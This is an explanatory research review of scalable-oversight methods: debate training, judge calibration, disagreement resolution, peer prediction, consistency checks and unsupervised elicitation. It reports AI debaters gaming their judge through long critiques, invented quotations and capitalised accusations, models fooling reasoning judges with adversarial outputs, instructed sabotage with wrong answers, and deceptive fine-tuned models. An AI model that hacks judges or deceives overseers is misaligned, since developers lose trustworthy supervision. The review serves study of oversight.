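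With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

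Even the baseline's peak accuracy was above the 66.7% that the judge scored on the same kind of problems, so Alice could become more accurate than the judge supervising her. Debate also worked under a mild form of sabotage, in which the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training still brought her back to about the same peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win.

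### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without some restriction of this kind. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

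Bob's reward explains much of this, because he gains whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it is right. One version of his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. He had learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems.

A weaker judge made this worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capitals. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level with the ordinary judge. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference, which matches Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals. A second round may be worthwhile mainly when the judge is easy to bluff.

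Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge by condemning every solution in harsh language. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions still became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, which led that team to limit how long the model could reason.

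A model can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose harsh critiques raise m from 0.1 to 0.6 and lower f from 0.4 to 0.2. The judge now approves 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so training still rewards solving the problem. But if Alice also had to forecast the verdict under a proper scoring rule, she would score best by reporting 40% for an answer she was certain was right. Debate training can thus produce more accurate answers and useless confidence figures from the same verdicts.

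In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone, using the answer key. He quickly learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, but learned slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could evidently distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but much of this information did not affect the verdict. Preliminary versions that allowed a draw, the closest option to "I don't know", did no better than the baseline.

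Using a better judge may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before deciding, then scored them with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. The models scored well by writing adversarial outputs, which fooled even strong judges such as GPT-4.1 and also earned high marks on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. Kenton and colleagues could recognise reward hacking because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer might use a second, stronger judge as a check, but that judge might be fooled too.

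### How sure are human judges?

Two studies of human judges measured confidence as well as accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single consultant, and answered again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, including 92 in the basic debate and 80 in consultancy.

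In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 judges assess claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which GPT-4o argued.

| Study and procedure | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | |
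| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | | 0.272 → 0.231 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | | 0.266 → 0.335 |

In Carro and colleagues' debates, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 improved and 18 got worse. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy started low, and the resulting 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing. The direct comparison with consultancy is even weaker evidence, because the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher.

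The confidence figures differ more sharply. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 points before the debate and by 10 afterwards. In consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25. Hearing a single persuasive consultant made people much more confident but no more accurate. These gaps are rough because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and someone guessing between two statements might reasonably write 0 or 50.

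Rahman and colleagues' Brier scores support the same conclusion and also show how much overconfidence remained after debate. Before either procedure, judges scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% every time. Consultancy made their score worse still, while debate improved it to 0.231. But 70.1% of verdicts after debate were right, so a judge who reported 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Judges therefore lost more through overconfidence than they gained by varying their confidence, and their overconfidence was greatest when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

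In the same study, when its counts are combined, judges who heard an unopposed consultant ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. So m was about 0.16 and f about 0.63. About half of the judges who began with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one changed their minds. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a model that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so an ordinary assistant should do less damage.

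Answers given with high confidence after a debate were still more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had judged a debate on their own with those who went on to discuss it in groups. Overall, 61.3% of their post-debate answers were right, compared with 75% of answers with a confidence of at least 85, which made up about a quarter of the total. If the confidence ratings are probabilities, the judges were overconfident, but a developer could still use the ratings to decide which verdicts to keep. For groups of three, weighting votes by confidence was the most accurate method, at 65.3%, though ordinary majority voting was close behind at 62.5%.

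### Paying judges for honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues went furthest in asking judges for probabilities. After each round, the judge divided 100% between the two answers and chose whether to continue. The final score was:

Score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule. A judge who stops at 90% loses 0.15 if right and 3.32 if wrong. The second term penalizes time, so continuing is worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn enough from another round. Judges received a place on a leaderboard for their scores, but no money.

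Under these rules, judges were fairly well calibrated after debates, though overconfident when they were nearly certain. A third of their mistakes came when they ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their reasoning. The judges saw the right answer after every debate, as the players in Zhou and colleagues' game did, so their calibration is probably close to the best we can expect from human judges.

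*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reports Brier scores for its 21 human judges. The scores varied less from person to person in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed widely in how they coped with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A developer who can't select judges by their record would value that consistency.

Debaters in Michael and colleagues' study argued for an assigned side, and their score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that side. Only the judge reported a probability, so a model trained as a debater under this rule would learn nothing about stating its own.

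### AI judges

Training on debates at scale would require AI judges to give most of the verdicts, and Carro and colleagues found that AI judges benefit from debate less reliably than people do. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The strong models probably knew most of the facts already, so reading the debates could help them little and could make their answers worse. The experiment is therefore a poor test of debate on questions where the judge doesn't know the facts.

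Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges false beliefs about the general subject, to see whether debate would correct them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Discussion among several copies of Sonnet didn't help. In panels of three, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite tendency.

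It isn't safe to use an AI judge's stated confidence as the missing probability either. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges, outside debate, and found gaps between confidence and accuracy at both ends of the scale. Kenton and colleagues' study doesn't show whether a developer could use the split of the judge's eight votes instead. It scored the judge only on whether its verdicts were right, so we can't tell from it whether answers with six of the eight votes are right 75% of the time. The votes also come from one model, so they can all share the same mistake.

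### Settling the disagreement instead

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with collaboration. Two models, called consultants, first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then states low, medium or high confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

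They tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two consultants started with the right answer. The figures below are accuracies averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
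| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random, which is discouraging for debate with very weak judges. Disagreement Resolution did much better, but on average the judge would have done slightly better still by ignoring the discussion and always taking the stronger consultant's first answer (last row). The discussion beat that rule only for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With a stronger judge, Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate disappeared.

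The consultants also nearly always reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of those 607 cases. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge approved it close to 100% of the time. The researchers assume that the consultants are trying to be honest, but two models trained on the judge's approval could learn to agree on whatever was easiest to defend.

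The outcome then depends on whether consultants know when to give way. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if both consultants are reasonably calibrated. To check the consultants' calibration, they converted low, medium and high confidence into 25%, 50% and 75% and calculated Brier scores. The scores were about 0.10 when a consultant ended a turn with the right answer and about 0.50 when it ended with the wrong one. They conclude that the consultants were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth and badly calibrated when they didn't.

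Scoring right and wrong answers separately is misleading, because any model that always sounds confident will show the same pattern. A model that reported "high" confidence every time would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, and GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54. Weighting each model's scores by how often it was right and wrong gives overall Brier scores between 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.25 for a model that always reported "medium" confidence.

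The proof relies on a bound: if a consultant chooses whichever answer it considers more likely, its share of wrong choices can't exceed four times its Brier score. This is because each wrong choice has a squared error of at least ¼. A Brier score of 0.10 would limit mistakes to 40%, but at 0.25 the consultant could be wrong every time. The coarse scale may explain some of the poor results, as may the choice of questions, on which two strong models had disagreed. But the method is meant for such questions, and the consultants' confidence was little help in deciding which of them should defer to the other. Jiang and colleagues did not train the consultants, so an obvious next test would be to train them with RLCR first and see whether they fall into fewer agreement traps.

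## Can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the answer?

Debate still ends with a verdict, and a judge who can't check the answer may approve whatever the debaters agree on. Peer prediction needs no verdict because it rewards each respondent according to how much their answer improves predictions of what other respondents will say. If several people have studied the same tablet, an honest report from one of them should help an outsider guess the others' reports, and an invented one should not.

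### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005) for product reviews and other ratings where an objective result may never arrive. They first show why a system shouldn't simply pay reviewers to agree. Suppose half of all products are good, and a buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. After a bad experience, a buyer should think less of the product, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A reviewer paid to agree with others will therefore hide the bad experience.

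Their remedy is to have the system use each report to forecast how likely another reviewer, the reference rater, is to report a good experience. The system then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a reviewer who had a bad experience and reports it honestly produces a forecast of 54% and scores −0.69 on average, while one who falsely reports a good experience produces a forecast of 71% and scores −0.75. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

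Later versions subtract the score that the forecast would have earned without the report, so that a report earns only what it adds. The following example does not come from a published paper. Two respondents answer a yes-or-no question. Each says yes 60% of the time, and each says yes 80% of the time when the other does. Both therefore say yes 48% of the time, and each says yes alone 12% of the time. When one says no, which happens 40% of the time, the other says yes with probability 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The score is:

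Score = log(probability of the other's answer given this one ÷ its probability beforehand)

| Report | The other says yes | The other says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | log(0.8/0.6) = +0.29 | log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 |
| No | log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 | log(0.7/0.4) = +0.56 |

A respondent who privately thinks the answer is yes expects the other to say yes with probability 80%:

Honest: 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 0.69 = +0.09

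Lying: −0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.56 = −0.44

A respondent who privately thinks no expects +0.18 from honesty and −0.40 from lying. Nobody has to know whether yes was correct.

### Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' system has to know how the respondents' answers are related. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, which gets around this by asking the respondents. Each gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score as the sum of two parts:

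Score = log(actual share giving this answer ÷ predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer does well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if few people gave it. The prediction score is highest when a respondent's forecast matches the actual shares.

Suppose 70% of a group think Nouadhibou is the capital of Mauritania and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 30% know it is Nouakchott but expect 80% to get it wrong. The predicted shares come to about 87% for Nouadhibou and 12% for Nouakchott. Nouadhibou's first-part score is log(0.70/0.87), about −0.22, and Nouakchott's is log(0.30/0.12), about +0.9. A majority vote would choose the wrong city, but this method chooses the right one because people who know the capital also know the common mistake. If nobody in the group knew the capital, there would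 be no informed minority for the method to find.

Mytsyk and colleagues used this score as the reward for training a language model. For each true-or-false question, in which the user pushed their own view, they sampled a group of responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. The share of answers that the model reversed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, even though it was given no correct answers in training. But all the responses came from one model, so the method could only bring out what that model already believed. If every sample names Nouadhibou and predicts that the others will too, the score is zero and training doesn't correct the answer.

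### Other ways to earn the reward

Honesty is usually one of several equilibria, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows for the original method. Respondents can also coordinate on a signal that everyone sees without effort but that is unrelated to quality, a case that *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses. If all essay graders marked by length, each grade would predict the others very well, and a grader who read the essays would lose money.

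People do learn to exploit this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which online workers could see what each combination of reports would pay. The experiment ran for many rounds, and the workers quickly converged on untruthful reports that paid better. Workers with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. A model trained with reinforcement learning also gets many rounds to discover which answers earn more reward.

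*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) points out that earlier mechanisms discourage experts from giving their real answer when they expect non-experts to disagree. It proposes asking experts to predict separately what less informed people will say, which assumes that experts know the common mistakes.

### Language models as respondents

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to answers in ordinary prose. Their algorithm gives models three roles:

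1. The source is the participant whose answer the algorithm is scoring.
2. The target is another participant who has answered the same question.
3. The expert, which can be a much weaker model, computes the probability of the target's answer twice, once with the source's answer in view and once without.

The source earns the log of the first probability minus the log of the second, as in the example above. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. It can also score the experts by the logarithmic rule, which rewards them for reporting honest probabilities.

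Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer by a fixed rule can't increase the information it carries about someone else's. But some alterations lose no information. If both respondents in the example always swapped yes and no, their answers would predict each other just as well, and an expert who knew about the swap would give them the same scores.

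Real models don't share a prior, so Theorem 2 lets the priors differ as long as they are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least:

(16K ÷ ε) × log(K ÷ ε + A ÷ δ)

K limits how far one answer can shift beliefs about another and how far the priors can differ. A is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. With K = 2, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

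In that experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers to questions in 85 subjects from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

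Peer prediction resisted deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on a participant's answer more than a capable expert, which can work out the answer alone. An honest answer therefore helps the weak expert more, and a misleading one does more damage.

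The scores are a much weaker guide to whether an individual answer is right. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation with correctness for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

They note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. They suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. A developer would then have to hope that the same expert was also best on questions nobody can check.

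### Would this reward produce calibration?

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question gives the expert no information about the other answers, so the two probabilities are equal and the score is log 1, or zero. An honest answer that carries any information scores above zero on average. If yes and no are equally common and two respondents agree 51% of the time, the average score for an honest answer is about 0.0002, which is still more than the score for abstaining. The basic mechanism therefore favours guessing, like an exam with no penalty for errors.

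A developer could reward abstention, but it is hard to choose the right amount. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.1 would tempt respondents who privately thought yes to abstain, because they would earn only 0.09 by answering honestly. Those who thought no would still answer, because they would earn 0.18. They earn more because "no" is the rarer answer, which doesn't make it more likely to be right.

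A model can be rewarded for saying "I don't know" if models tend to abstain on the same questions, because one model's abstention then helps the expert predict the others. But this rewards a model for abstaining when its peers do. A model would lose reward if it were the only one to say, correctly, that a Linear A tablet is unreadable.

Participants could state probabilities as part of their answers. This should help with discrimination, since answering a firm "Nouakchott" at both 55% and 95% confidence hides a difference that may help predict other answers. But it doesn't ensure calibration, because peer prediction can reward a model for putting its answers in a useful order without rewarding it for using the right numbers. Suppose every participant writes 99% when its confidence is 70%, and 70% when its confidence is 55%. An expert who has learned this habit can extract the same information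 from the inflated figures as from honest ones, so the scores don't change.

Bayesian truth serum uses a proper scoring rule, but it scores each respondent's numerical forecast of other people's answers. In Mytsyk and colleagues' training, the "other people" were samples from the same model, so the prediction score rewarded the model for knowing how consistently it answered. This is much like the faithful calibration that Liu and colleagues trained.

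### Shared misconceptions

The main objection to peer prediction is that respondents who share a misconception predict one another very well. In another made-up case, an expert initially gives each of the two Mauritanian cities 50%. The expert expects the target to name Nouadhibou with probability 80% if the source names it, and 30% if the source names Nouakchott. But 80% of the other participants wrongly believe that Nouadhibou is the capital.

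Naming Nouadhibou: 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = +0.19

Naming Nouakchott: 0.8 × log(0.3/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.7/0.5) = −0.34

A source that knows both the capital and what its peers believe does better by repeating their mistake. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that participants and experts have similar expectations about each other's answers. The theorems also define honesty as reporting what you believe, so models that believe the capital is Nouadhibou and say so count as honest.

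Qiu and colleagues have a partial reply. They argue that a better-informed source can teach the expert to simulate less informed targets, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For example, a source could write "The capital is Nouakchott, but many people think it is Nouadhibou". Their participants typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words, which leaves room for such remarks, but participants would include one only if they knew about the mistake and had a reason to mention it.

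Further tests checked whether the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. It still worked with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher once they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored higher. These tests cover deliberate lies. Honest mistakes differ because models with similar training data may all learn the same falsehood, whereas a model instructed to lie can invent many different ones.

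The results by subject are less reassuring. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best in subjects where an answer follows from a chain of reasoning, and many of those answers can be checked in other ways.

Models also make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much more often models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance, and found that more capable models make more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models that share a developer or architecture. Adding participants therefore gives less protection than Theorem 2 suggests, because their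 priors aren't independent draws.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters both say 60%, they miss by the same amount whatever happens, even if 60% was the best possible forecast. But the correlation does mean that a second model's agreement adds little evidence.

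*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and divided their shared errors into those that show up as contradictions and those that are invisible because both models accept a false claim and consistently reject the true one. It also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

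### Do the answers fit together?

A developer can also find errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions, such as when Damani and colleagues' model gave rival answers probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give a simple example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give them at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

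The general method is to find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then look for answers that violate that relation. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes treated a suspect more favourably after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's criminal history.

Consistency checks can find errors even in systems that are far better than any human judge. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. In 0.6% of them, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even an amateur can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced these failures by a factor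 of only 3 to 6.6, and a search designed to find inconsistencies found as many as nine times more than random sampling.

The inconsistency between probabilities can also be measured in money. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will raise rates in March and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell the model a $0.60 bet that rates will rise and a $0.50 bet that they won't, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, for a guaranteed profit of $0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency with a version of this guaranteed profit that is more sensitive to contradictions near 0% and 100%.

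*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against language models' forecasts about stock returns. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

Repairing an inconsistency can improve forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as Kong and colleagues' correction for overconfident chat models does, but consistency alone guarantees very little. Asked for Mauritania's capital, a model could give 90% to Nouadhibou and 10% to Nouakchott, the correct answer, and also give 90% to the claim that the capital is the more northerly of the two. These probabilities are consistent, so only someone who knew the answer could be sure of profiting by betting against them. If the model did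 the same for 100 countries and the city it rated most likely was the capital in 60 of them, it would pass every consistency check but have an expected calibration error of 0.30.

### Labels that fit together

Coherence can also supply training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to bring out what a pretrained model already knows about a task without telling it any answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of:

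α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the model assigns a probability to each example's label after reading all the other labelled examples. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logs of these probabilities, and α sets its weight. Labels that all follow one idea, such as "this solution is correct", are easier to predict from each other. Labelling every example "true" would also make the labels very predictable, so the second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true".

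The algorithm can't try every combination of labels, so it starts by labeling a few examples at random, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the total and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on the resulting labels.

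| Task | Coherence labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

The TruthfulQA result matters most for shared misconceptions, because its questions are about common false beliefs. The 70-billion-parameter model could apparently distinguish what is true from what people often say, at least on this well-known public test, which it may have seen during pre-training. Wen and colleagues also used the method to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels, rating it higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

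The method finds whichever concept makes the labels most predictable, which may not be the one the developer wants. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem would lead to that rule.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods on harder cases. In one, politicians' statements could be sorted by truth or by political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when prompted to judge truth. In another, almost all the training examples were correct, just as almost all the examples in a collection of computer code might be harmless.

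Their third test comes closest to measuring whether a model is calibrated about its own ignorance. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgments that have no agreed answer. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political statements in between. No method reliably did well on any of the three tests. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

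Internal coherence maximisation labels every example true or false, and it favours labels that the model can infer confidently from the other labelled examples. It has no label for "nobody can tell", which is a serious limitation for calibration. A developer would need some other way to decide which questions to leave out.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats debate and internal coherence maximisation as ways of searching for the most coherent set of answers, and proves that this improves a model when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of how the data arose. That condition plausibly holds for school maths, where the training text contains millions of worked examples. But the most coherent set of scholars' guesses about Linear A may still be wrong about every tablet.
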